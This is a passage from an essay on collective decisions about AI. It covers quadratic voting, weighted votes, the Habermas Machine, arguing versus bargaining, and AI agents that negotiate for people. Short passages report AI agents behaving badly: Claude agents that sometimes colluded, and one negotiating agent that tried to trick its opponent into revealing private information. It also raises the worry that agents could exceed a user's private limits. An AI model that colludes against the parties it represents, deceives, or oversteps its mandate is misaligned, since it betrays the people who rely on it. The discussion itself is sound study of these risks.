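Quadratic voting lets the third district respond. If each district has 100 credits to divide between the two stores, and buys votes on each in proportion to its stakes, both stores pass in the first case and both fail in the second. But the first two districts can still agree to each spend all their credits on their own store and none against the other's. Each store then gets 10 votes in favour and about 7 against, so both pass in the second case too.

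Many people object to selling votes because it lets the rich buy political power. *Impartiality and Democracy* argues that the common objections to vote trading do not apply to vote credits. Its own objection is that if citizens ought to vote impartially, for what is fair to everyone, then inviting them to spend credits on whatever they most want encourages the wrong attitude. A defender of vote credits could answer that people can spend them on behalf of others, as a city legislator might have done for Donovan's wildfire bill.

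Bargaining also reflects how strongly people feel, but it lets a developer that can move its data centre abroad demand looser safety rules in return for staying. In a quadratic vote with equal credits, the developer's owners would get no extra credits for being able to leave. If anything, they would have reason to spend their credits on other issues, because the rules would matter less to them. Their threat to leave could still sway voters who feared losing jobs.

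Bargaining protects a party that would otherwise lose on everything. The minority in the bottom row of the table could refuse to agree until it got something in return. Under quadratic voting, it has no veto and can lose both issues.

### Collusion and fake accounts

Because each extra vote on an issue costs more than the last, people can get more votes for their credits by dividing the credits among several voters. One person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes on an issue. If she could split the credits among 100 people who would each buy one vote for her, or among 100 fake accounts, she would have 100 votes. If every vote had the same price, splitting the credits would not get her any more votes.

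*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that fake accounts will be a particular problem once AI agents can create them cheaply. An election authority that checks identities could prevent most of them, but this would be much harder in an online consultation about a chatbot used around the world. The paper also reports research suggesting that quadratic voting is less resistant to bribery than linear voting.

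Real people can collude too, as the two districts did. Weyl's *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (2015) examined collusion and other departures from the model, and *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes the method on this basis as "somewhat robust" against certain forms of collusion and fraud. Goodman and Porter, in *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?* (2020), are more doubtful, because the case for efficiency appears to assume that members of special interest groups do not share information, which trade unions and industry associations exist partly to do. One possible fix is to give less weight to support from people who belong to the same groups. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) develops such a formula for crowdfunding and shows how to extend it to voting. The fix would also penalize blind users who agree because they have the same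 problem.

Exaggeration is less of a danger than in an ordinary survey, where people can mark everything as very important. With a fixed budget of credits, people who overstate one concern must understate another. They can still misrepresent what they want by saving credits on issues they expect to win, as the Colorado legislators apparently did.

A different problem arises when voters want the same thing but know different amounts. *Toward Web 4.0* cites a result that quadratic voting can do worse than linear voting in such cases, because the rising price of extra votes can push better-informed voters towards abstaining. Many questions about AI safety are partly of this kind. If everyone wants a grid controller that doesn't fail and only a few engineers have noticed a flaw in it, the vote needs to measure knowledge rather than strength of feeling.

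### Power in proportion to stakes

Even an accurate measure of how much people care may be a poor guide to how much their interests should count. Someone might spend all her credits on stopping a chatbot from ever discussing a religion she dislikes. A hospital patient might spend none on the grid controller because nobody told him that his treatment depends on it. People who are used to being mistreated may also ask for very little.

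Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that power should be proportional to people's stakes, meaning how much a decision affects their interests, and that people with nothing at stake should have no vote. Interests include human flourishing, not just money, but feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to earn more power. On their view, equal votes are right for a general election because everyone's stakes are roughly equal, but wrong when a majority with little at stake can impose a large loss on a minority.

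In the opening example, the vote of each person who loses would count three times as much as the vote of each person who gains. The rule would fail by 120 to 60, even if nobody had any other issue to trade against it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that equal votes sometimes produce the same result by accident, because people with little at stake often stay at home. Here, the minority would win if more than a third of the majority stayed at home.

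They also prove that weighting votes by stakes prevents voting cycles, provided that each person votes according to their interests and the weights are set separately for each pair of options. In the earlier example about fasting advice, majorities preferred refusing to warning, warning to complying, and complying to refusing. Suppose each group's interest in an option runs from 0 for its worst to 1 for its best, and is 0.9 for the cautious group's second choice, 0.5 for the informative group's and 0.1 for the blunt group's. The cautious and blunt groups still prefer refusing to warning, but each has only 0.1 at stake while the informative group has 1, so warning beats refusing. Warning also beats complying, by 1.4 to 1, so the cycle disappears.

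Like bargaining formulas, weighted voting requires someone to supply information that rankings do not contain, but it needs only the size of each person's stake. It is often fairly clear that a decision matters a lot to people who live near a substation, even when nobody knows how they will vote.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that their principle shows people more respect than equal votes do, because equal votes can let many small interests outweigh a large one. Voters given less weight may disagree. If Christiano is right that people need to see that society treats them as equals, they will find a weight assigned by an official much harder to accept than one vote each. Quadratic voting has an advantage here, since everyone starts with the same credits and decides where to spend them. But it gives no credits to people who cannot vote, such as young children, whereas Brighouse and Fleurbaey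 would count their stakes and have trustees or the wider electorate represent them.

Supporters of weighted votes also disagree about the weights. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby think that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's version faces serious objections, and they defend a different criterion based on personal autonomy. An AI developer could argue that a blackout cap threatens its employees' livelihoods, while residents could argue that it protects their lives. Somebody would have to decide how these stakes compare before a weighted vote on the cap, and both groups would want a say in that decision.

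## The Habermas Machine: agreement through argument

Quadratic voting lets people show how strongly they want something, but a good argument may change what they want. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) describe an AI system that helps small groups look for a position they can all support. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

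### How the system drafts a group statement

Participants work in groups of about five. Each person spends five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually with reasons. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 statements of what the group has in common. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 statements, based on what that participant wrote. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several winners. The participants rank those themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.

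Participants then write private criticisms of the selected statement. The system uses these to draft revised statements, and the participants rank the new finalists. Finally, they choose between the original winner and the top-ranked revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. Suppose three of the five people favour a compromise, but the model has drafted it in three slightly different wordings, and each of these people ranks a different wording first. The other two rank a rival statement first. If only first choices counted, the rival would win with two votes. Compared head-to-head, every wording of the compromise beats the rival by three to two, so one of them wins. If the majorities form a cycle, as in the earlier example about fasting, the method discards the narrowest majorities until a winner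 emerges.

An earlier version of the system used scores instead of rankings. Suppose the second model predicts that four people would give one statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth would give it 2, while all five would give another statement 5. The first statement has the higher total, but the second is better for the person who likes the result least. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the researchers had tried choosing by the total and by the lowest score. They now prefer rankings, because scores assume that strength of feeling can be compared between people, and may reward exaggeration. In this example, rankings would select the first statement by four to one. The participants have no say in which rule the system uses.

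### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system in 2023 with 5,734 adults in Britain. Most came from an online research platform, and only a group of 200, recruited for a virtual citizens' assembly, was representative of the population. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in deliberation, mistakenly describes all the participants as a representative sample.

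One experiment compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, the researchers picked one member at random, trained that person to write group statements, and offered a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs, and this experiment had no round of criticism, so it tested drafting more than mediation. The machine's statements were also longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the group's opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

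The criticisms improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original in about two thirds of cases. They also preferred it to a revision the system made without seeing their criticisms, so a second attempt alone does not explain their preference.

The researchers measured changes of opinion using the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed, whichever was larger. A group of five that splits three to two has a gap of 20 points, and one that splits four to one has a gap of 60. The gap grew by about eight points on average, as would happen if one group in five moved from three-to-two to four-to-one and the rest stayed the same. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of rounds and had not changed in 60%.

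In another 75 groups, participants read and rated one another's opinions without any mediation, and their level of agreement did not change. But they could not reply to one another, so the comparison does not show that the machine works better than a conversation. Views also converged when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so a good common statement may help people agree no matter who writes it.

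The machine's statements reflected both majority and minority opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and an analysis of the text found that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Participants' opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The citizens' assembly met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

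| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two shifts than for the other three, and views on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people had changed their minds because the machine's statements favored one side. But the assembly heard no experts and had no fact-finding stage, and the system does not check facts. If several members had wrongly believed that crime was rising, their statement could have repeated the error.

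### Follow-ups and critiques

The system's language models were based on one from 2022, so its 56% success rate against amateurs is a poor guide to how well a current model would draft. The procedure's design raises questions that better models would not settle.

One question is how to include more people. Tessler and colleagues (2026) worry that a single statement for a large group might be short and bland, and hard to check against a thousand opinions. They suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for all ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. But if six people can decide a table's statement, six tables can decide a cluster's, and six clusters can decide the final one, then 216 people at the right tables could determine the result for 1,000.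 Letting everyone rank the candidates for the final statement would reduce this danger.

The second model may also predict rankings less accurately for some people, especially those who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. They add that the system is not meant to produce binding policies on its own.

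*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes several critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with Habermas's theory. People who argue in good faith assume that they could agree, but that is no reason to steer them towards agreement. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimize, which data to train on and how to combine rankings already favours a particular idea of what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández think such tools can take the politics out of political questions. Tessler and colleagues can reply to Volpe that a group statement may record a disagreement, for example that the group accepts one point and is divided on another. But selecting statements for their popularity does nothing in particular to keep awkward disagreements in them.

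Other critics object to the loss of personal contact. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) found in a German survey experiment that people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI ran it. *Habermolt* (2026) instead delegates the deliberation to AI representatives, because participants in the original system still have to read, write and come back. This saves people time, but they may miss arguments that would have changed their minds.

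### Arguing and bargaining in Philadelphia and Paris

The political theorist Jon Elster distinguishes two ways of reaching agreement. People who argue try to persuade one another with reasons, while people who bargain exchange threats and promises. In *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French version of a 1995 essay, he explains that someone who argues claims that a statement is valid, whereas someone who bargains claims that a threat or promise is credible.

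Suppose a grid operator tells residents that waiting for human approval makes blackouts more likely. The residents can check this, and if it is true, they may change their minds about how much autonomy is safe. If the operator instead threatens to close a local depot unless they agree, they learn nothing about safety. They may give in to keep the depot, but they will have reason to reopen the question once the threat is gone.

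Elster's main examples are the convention that wrote the American constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 and the assembly that wrote France's first constitution between 1789 and 1791. In Philadelphia, states threatened to leave the Union unless they got their way. The threat failed for states that wanted seats in the Senate to depend on population. It worked for states that wanted to keep slavery, but that did not make slavery any easier to justify. The French assembly deliberated first under an unsuccessful threat from the king's troops and later under successful pressure from crowds.

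Most real negotiations mix bargaining with argument. Unions and employers threaten each other with strikes and lockouts, but they also argue about next year's inflation, which Elster notes they can't bargain over any more than they could bargain over tomorrow's weather.

Bargainers also have reasons to disguise their bargaining. Elster's *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* observes that small and large states in Philadelphia both appealed to equality, the small states meaning equal influence for states and the large ones equal influence for voters. John Dickinson of Delaware said it would be "unfair" to leave some states without a senator, while James Madison of Virginia, the largest state, called any departure from proportional representation "unjust". Damele's *Argumentation, negotiation and persuasion in constitution-making processes* quotes Elster's view that even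 purely self-interested people may be "forced or induced" to use the language of impartial argument.

The disguise limits what they can ask for. Elster gives two reasons. A principle that fits the speaker's interests too neatly convinces nobody, so the speaker has to choose one that fits less well and give something up. Someone who has publicly appealed to a principle also can't easily drop it when it becomes inconvenient. Suppose an AI developer with 900 employees wants to avoid safety audits. Proposing to exempt companies with fewer than 1,000 employees would look suspicious, so the developer argues that audits should depend on how dangerous a system is. If it later builds a dangerous system, its rivals can hold it to that principle.

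This works only if some people really care about principles, since otherwise nobody would gain by appealing to them. Elster gives the example of Václav Havel's movement in Czechoslovakia. After communism fell, it could have chosen an electoral system that would have let it sweep the first elections. It chose proportional representation instead, so that other parties, including the Communists, would have seats.

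Bargainers can disguise a threat as a warning, which describes what will happen anyway rather than what the speaker will choose to do. Altman's remark that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act was phrased as a warning. A warning is easier to challenge than an open threat because others can ask whether it is true, in this case whether OpenAI would really be unable to comply.

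Much of this depends on whether the debate is public. The Philadelphia convention met in secret, and Madison later said this left members free to change their minds, because they had not committed themselves in public. Elster agrees that vanity can stop people from backing down, but thinks secrecy may also encourage threats.

### Habermas and Mansbridge on fair negotiation

In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas accepts that people may have to bargain when their interests conflict and argument gives them no shared reason to prefer one outcome. But he requires that the bargain leave everyone better off than no agreement would, without letting anyone free-ride on the others or exploit them. The parties must have equal opportunities to put pressure on one another. Everyone affected must also be able to accept the bargaining procedure on the basis of reasons, so the parties cannot settle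 the procedure by bargaining too.

The last condition offers a way to resolve the earlier dispute between supporters of Nash's solution and supporters of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which they could not settle by bargaining. Habermas would have them argue instead about the axioms and about whether the operators may count a fallback of 0.3. If they still disagreed, his theory would probably lead back to a majority vote, which he treats as a provisional end to a discussion that the losing side can reopen.

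The condition of equal power is hard to meet. A novelist who objects to an AI developer's use of her books cannot meet it alone, though a writers' union might come closer.

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge thinks Habermas classes too much as bargaining rather than argument. In 2010 she and eight co-authors, including Estlund, argued that people may state and pursue their own interests within deliberation, as long as they do not coerce one another. In *Deliberative and Non-Deliberative Negotiations*, Mansbridge counts several kinds of agreement as deliberative on this basis. In one kind, people agree on a rule for different reasons, as when one person supports a blackout cap to protect patients and another to protect factories. In another, they divide something cooperatively, looking for a fair share without using threats.

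In a third kind, integrative negotiation, the parties look for terms that give each side what it cares about most. Suppose full autonomy for the grid controller would save the operators £10 million a year by day and £2 million at night. Residents would value the harm to themselves at £2 million by day and £10 million at night, when fewer engineers are on duty. If the two sides compromise on half autonomy around the clock, the operators save £6 million and the residents bear £6 million of harm. With full autonomy by day and none at night, the operators save £10 million and the residents bear only £2 million of harm. To find these terms, both sides have to explain what they want and why, which a party will be reluctant to do if it expects the other to exploit the information.

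Mansbridge accepts that democracies also need negotiations in which people use coercive power. She would judge these partly by how equal that power is, which brings her close to Habermas again. They still disagree about cooperative negotiations. If public deliberation gives a rule authority, then on Mansbridge's view an agreement between residents and operators to limit night-time autonomy could have some of that authority, provided nobody coerced anyone.

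### Whether the Habermas Machine is a form of argument

In Elster's terms, participants in the Habermas Machine do not bargain. They have nothing to withhold and lose nothing if the group fails to agree. If one of them wrote a threat, the others would see it only if the group statement repeated it, and the person who wrote it would still submit only one of the five rankings. This removes most of the threat advantage that shaped the Hollywood contracts.

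It is less clear that the participants argue. They give reasons, and some of those reasons reach the others through the group statement, but nobody has to answer them. Suppose four people want AI to mark school exams, and the fifth objects that it gives lower marks to pupils who write in dialect. In a discussion, the others would be under some pressure to show that this is false or unimportant. Here they can give first place to a statement that ignores it. The fifth person can repeat the objection when criticising that statement, and the revised statements did give minorities extra weight on average. But that weight reflects people's positions, whether or not they had good reasons for them.

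The clergyman and deputy Emmanuel Sieyès criticized a similar procedure in the French assembly. Elster reports that Sieyès thought it absurd for citizens to form opinions in private, vote, and go home to revise them separately if no majority emerged. Sieyès believed an assembly existed so that people could listen to one another and change their minds. The Habermas Machine is better than that procedure because participants see a statement that draws on what the others wrote, but they still revise their views alone.

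Participants who work in private don't have to defend an earlier position in front of the others, which is the advantage Madison saw in secrecy. But privacy also removes the audience that discourages hypocrisy. A participant could appeal to free choice on one question and reject it on the next without anyone knowing.

The procedure is therefore closest to a drafting service followed by a vote. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, people voted on statements that other participants had written. Here, a model writes the statements and predicts which ones should go to a real vote. The result could be a useful draft for a legislature, but approval by five participants gives it no authority over anyone else.

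Tessler and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that political parties could use such a system to negotiate the wording of a law, or states to negotiate an international agreement. Negotiators with that much at stake would have reason to misstate their views if doing so got their side a better draft. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the system assumes people are sincere.

### Sharing electricity and ranking patients

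Some disputes about AI are mainly about how to divide something. Suppose an AI data centre and a town's factories both want the 100 megawatts that a new power line will carry. They can argue about how much each could use and how many jobs depend on it. But once they agree on the facts, no argument is likely to show that 55 megawatts for the data centre is right and 50 is wrong, so they may reasonably bargain over the split.

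If the data centre can move abroad and the factories can't, its owner will get better terms. A regulator could reduce this advantage by giving each side 50 megawatts to start with and letting either buy part of the other's share. The owner could still threaten to leave, but the factories would keep their 50 megawatts if it did.

Bargaining is much less suited to moral disputes. Suppose a hospital system plans to use AI to rank patients waiting for a kidney, and people disagree about whether the AI may count age against them. One side says a kidney usually gives a younger patient more years of life. The other says counting age penalizes people for having stayed healthy until they were old. If a large hospital threatened to leave the scheme unless age counted, the threat would give no one a reason to think that age should count. Giving age half the proposed weight would also not be right just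 because it lies halfway between the two sides.

People who disagree about this need to answer one another's reasons, which the Habermas Machine does not require them to do. Answering them can take a long time. Tessler and colleagues describe a 20-year process in the United States in which public consultations on kidney allocation led to a formula with ten variables. If people still disagree at the end, a vote can settle what the hospitals do.

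Many disputes do not fit neatly into either class. A grid operator may see a blackout cap as a way of dividing costs, while someone who depends on a ventilator sees it as a question of whether others may risk her life to save money. The operator would benefit from the first description, because it would open the cap to bargaining. On Habermas's view, the two sides must argue about which description is right before they can bargain.

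## AI agents that negotiate for people

A handful of negotiators could divide the capacity of a power line between a data centre and some factories, but most rules affect too many people to be negotiated this way. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, proposes giving everyone an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them with millions of other agents. A mother's agent could charge diesel trucks for entering her street because her child has asthma, and a truck's agent would work out whether to pay or take another route. Each agent would have a mandate from the person it represents, unlike a system that simulates what people would accept.

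### Coase on the cost of making a deal

Krier's proposal builds on the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose a data centre tests its diesel generators at night. The tests are worth £500 to the owner, and the noise bothers the only neighbour as much as losing £300 would. If the neighbour has a legal right to quiet, the owner can offer £400 for permission, and both gain. If the owner has a right to make noise, the neighbour would pay at most £300 for silence, which the owner would refuse. The tests go ahead either way, and the law affects only whether the neighbour is paid.

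This works only if bargaining is cheap. Suppose the noise instead costs 1,000 neighbours 30p each. The total harm is still £300, so a deal would create a gain of £200. But if it costs £1 to find each neighbour and agree terms, the talks would cost £1,000 and nobody would start them. Coase thought costs like these were normal and could sometimes justify regulation. If agents could negotiate for 1p per neighbour, the talks would cost £10 and leave £190 to share. *The Coasean Singularity?* also expects agents to cut such costs dramatically. Obadia (2026) imagines agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate cheaply for everyone. That thesis was written for another programme at ARIA, the agency behind Safeguarded AI.

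Large groups have another problem, which easier communication does not solve. If each neighbour has a right to quiet, any one of them can block the deal by demanding the whole £190. Krier suggests a club in which members privately enter the least they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone would receive the same price, so nobody could gain by inflating their entry. But a common price has to satisfy the most reluctant member. If one neighbour has a newborn and wants 80p, everyone gets 80p, the bill comes to £800, and the owner walks away from a deal that could have benefited everyone.

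Paying members whatever they entered would avoid this, but would give them a reason to ask for more. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if everyone has a veto and nobody can observe what the others stand to lose, the chance of agreement falls towards zero as the group grows, even when the deal is worth making. This holds under fairly general assumptions. Krier would tax people on the price they claim, and make coalitions that block a project compensate those who lose out as a result. These measures should reduce holdouts, but they work by making refusal expensive, and somebody needs the authority to impose them on people who never agreed to them.

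### Representatives in a group decision

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether a model can stand in for a particular person in a group decision. Using data from the Habermas Machine experiments, they trained models on the criticisms that 1,828 participants had written of their groups' draft statements. The models then wrote criticisms on behalf of 462 other people, based on each person's opinion and the draft.

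Jarrett and colleagues judged a representative by its effect on the group's final statement, not by whether it matched the person's words. A representative succeeded if participants would be as satisfied with the final statement as with the one their own criticisms had produced. Estimated satisfaction fell little or not at all when trained models replaced one or all members of a group, but it fell clearly when models without that training did.

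In one case, a participant accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model, with 30 billion parameters, generated the same objection. The smaller one, with one billion, generated a response that agreed with the draft and omitted the objection.

A test based on outcomes can miss an agent's failure to pass on an objection. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the mediating system tends to disregard outlying criticisms, so one bad representative in a group of five may not change the outcome. An agent that drops an objection therefore counts as faithful if the system would have ignored it anyway, even though the person might have wanted the others to consider it. The satisfaction scores also came from a model rather than the participants. Jarrett and colleagues built these representatives for simulations and do not advocate using them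 in place of accountable humans.

### Anthropic's office markets

In December 2025 Anthropic set up a market in which Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what price. The agents then haggled on the company's messaging system without asking anyone to approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, one of which left a participant with a duplicate of a snowboard he already owned. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

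The researchers also ran three parallel versions of the market, making four in total. In two of the four, they secretly gave each person an even chance of having Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

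People hardly noticed a difference between the two models' deals. They rated them almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale where 4 meant balanced. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to its results.

In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees brought in books to exchange. After a five-minute chat with its user, each agent ranked ten books that the user had also ranked. Agents and users agreed on which of two books was better for 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found this surprisingly good for such a short chat, and concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about people. A ventilator user would want her agent to understand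 her much better than this before it settled a blackout cap, because a wrong guess would matter far more than one about a summer read.

*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to help everyone get a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Haiku to Opus raised scores by about six times as much.

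### Evidence from simulated negotiations

A stronger model also seems to help when the goods are imaginary. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran a simulated business and bargained with its suppliers. Accepting a supplier's opening quote scored 0.50, and driving the price down to the supplier's costs would have scored 1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.81, and Kimi K2.6 scored lowest, at 0.60. Differences between models were about four times as large as differences between types of supplier. Anthropic considers its own results similar to those of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which studied shoppers' agents bargaining with sellers' agents.

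*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results. It tested older models, and size is only a rough guide to ability, so the two findings may well be compatible. It also found that buyers' agents did worse against a monopoly, whichever model they used.

Evidence on the best style of bargaining is mixed. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School had agents conduct more than 180,000 negotiations over matters such as jobs and leases. Colliander reports that warm agents consistently beat cold, ruthless ones, whereas ruthless agents had a small advantage in Anthropic's book market. One agent tried to trick its opponent into revealing private information. Yale has since compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations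 Asks* (2026), but Yale's announcement did not name the winner.

These market studies provide little evidence about bargaining over a public rule. A buyer can measure success by the price, but a person who wants both lower bills and fewer blackouts may not know, until asked, how much of one they would give up for the other.

### What a person authorizes

Companies already use AI agents to negotiate supply contracts and are still deciding how much authority to give them, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Anyone who sent an agent to bargain over a rule would also have to decide how much authority to give it.

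Suppose a resident tells her agent that she wants lower bills but worries about blackouts. The agent infers that she would accept a more autonomous grid controller for £40 a year off her bill, and agrees to an autonomy level of 0.75 in return for £45. She authorized it to negotiate, but whether she consented to 0.75 depends on how accurate the inference was. If she would have wanted £100, the agent misjudged her, and she is not much better off than someone whose agreement a company merely simulated.

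A more precise mandate would help. Colliander reports that Anthropic has explored asking users to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, setting out the agent's task and rules. The resident could forbid anything above 0.7. But if the operators' agent could read that limit, it would ask for exactly 0.7. She would therefore want to disclose which subjects her agent may settle but keep the limit private. Her agent might then exceed the limit. Courts often hold someone to a deal that a human agent made against private instructions, if that person gave the other side good reason to think the agent had authority. It is less clear how this applies to software.

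Agents may also concede too much under pressure. Anthropic once had a version of Claude run a small shop in its office, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. That was an older model, and newer ones may resist pressure better, but the operators' agents they negotiate with will also be more capable.

The resident could catch a bad concession by reviewing the terms before they take effect, but review takes time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the company's non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* also notes that people tend to tune out repeated requests for approval. Anthropic's coding tool can instead show the user a whole plan to edit and approve, and the user can still step in later. A resident could similarly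 approve a negotiating plan and the final terms, and let the agent bargain in between. Project Deal had no such approval step, and Anthropic says agents should not work that way outside an experiment.

A person should also be able to dismiss her agent at any time. But dismissing it after it makes a deal cannot cancel the deal, or nobody could rely on deals made by agents. Being able to dismiss the agent therefore protects her only if she learns what it is about to accept.

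Human negotiators combine these powers in different ways.

| Negotiator | Who approves the final terms | How people can withdraw authority | Whom the terms bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer settling a dispute | The client | The client can dismiss the lawyer | The client |
| Union negotiator | Usually the members, by vote | Members can replace the leaders | Every worker the union represents |
| Elected representative | The legislature, by vote | Voters can choose someone else at the next election | Everyone under the law |
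| Agent in Project Deal | The agent | Users could not intervene once trading began | The two users |

A personal agent is most like a lawyer. American lawyers must follow the client's decision on whether to settle, and they need a licence. Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI agents might need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their client.

An elected representative has vaguer instructions than an AI agent but more authority. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgment and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. Voters who disagreed with him could see how he voted and remove him. A legislature's laws also bind people who voted for the losing candidate. A resident's agent has only the authority she gives it, so even a million agents together have no authority over anyone except their users. A union can bind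 workers who did not choose it, but only because labour law gives it that power.

### Unequal agents

If operators can afford better agents than residents, negotiated rules will probably favour the operators. Economists can represent a difference in bargaining skill by giving the parties different weights in Nash's formula. Suppose that in the earlier grid example the operators have weight w and the residents have weight 1 − w. Raising each party's utility to the power of its weight and maximizing the product gives x = 2w/(1 + w).

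| Operators' weight | Autonomy x | Residents' utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.824 | 0.42 |

This advantage comes on top of any threat advantage, because nobody's fallback has changed. Unequal bargaining weights also violate Nash's symmetry axiom, so a defender of agent bargaining cannot appeal to Nash's axioms to show that a deal between unequal agents is fair.

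Krier's answer is public funding, either for basic agents, like public defenders, or for vouchers that people could spend on an agent they choose. He also expects agents to become very cheap. A household today usually has no negotiator, so even a mediocre agent could improve its position. Vaccaro makes the same point about people who could never afford a representative, but warns that the gap will widen if the best agents go mostly to the rich. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues also see a risk of greater inequality and discuss auctions as a way for agents to allocate resources fairly.

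A voucher for a weaker agent would leave much of the gap. A law could require both sides to use the same model with the same computing budget. This would remove most of the difference in skill, but not the difference in wealth. Krier accepts that a poor farmer may sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs cash, and a good agent would get him only a somewhat better price.

Krier also relies on competition, expecting users to notice and leave agents that serve them badly. Project Deal gives some reason to doubt this, because people with the weaker model hardly noticed that they had done worse. The stakes were small, and people might check a salary or a lease more carefully. But a user sees only the deal she got, not the one a better agent would have made, so she would learn more from published tests than from her own experience.

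### Agents from a company with a stake in the rule

Suppose agents are negotiating a rule that would make AI developers pay for damage their systems cause. Most residents would be using an agent from a company that would have to pay. Even if the company never ordered its agents to lose, a slight tendency to treat low liability as reasonable would be enough to favor the company, and no single user could detect it.

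In Krier's scheme, the provider's terms limit what an agent will do for its user, within the bounds of the law. He argues that users who dislike the terms can switch to a competitor. Switching helps when a company's interests differ from its competitors', but less when they share an interest, such as low liability. Using the same model on both sides of a negotiation carries a different risk. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that groups of Claude agents sometimes colluded, which could be harmful if they were supposed to represent opposing parties.

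Testers could look for bias by having the same agents negotiate two otherwise identical liability rules, one for AI developers and one for carmakers. If residents' agents conceded more to the developers, the provider would have to explain why. Lawyers generally may not act for a client when their own interests seriously conflict with the client's, unless the client knows and agrees. A similar rule for agents would at least make providers disclose their interest.

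A union or consumer group could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. The provider could not control the group's copy later, but the copy would still have any bias from its original training, and it might be a worse negotiator. In *E-Commerce Bench*, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 had the lowest bargaining score, and Claude Opus 4.7, which is not open-weight, had the highest. Two models are too few to show a general difference, but people may sometimes have to choose between a skilful agent and one they can trust.

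### Bargaining without public reasons

A truck company's agent would learn that driving on one street costs more than driving on another, but it would not need to learn that a child on the more expensive street has asthma. If drivers and councillors heard the reason, they might decide to keep diesel trucks away from homes altogether, which would also protect a child whose parents had no agent or had set the wrong price. A price shows how much someone wants something, but other people cannot examine or answer it as they can a reason.

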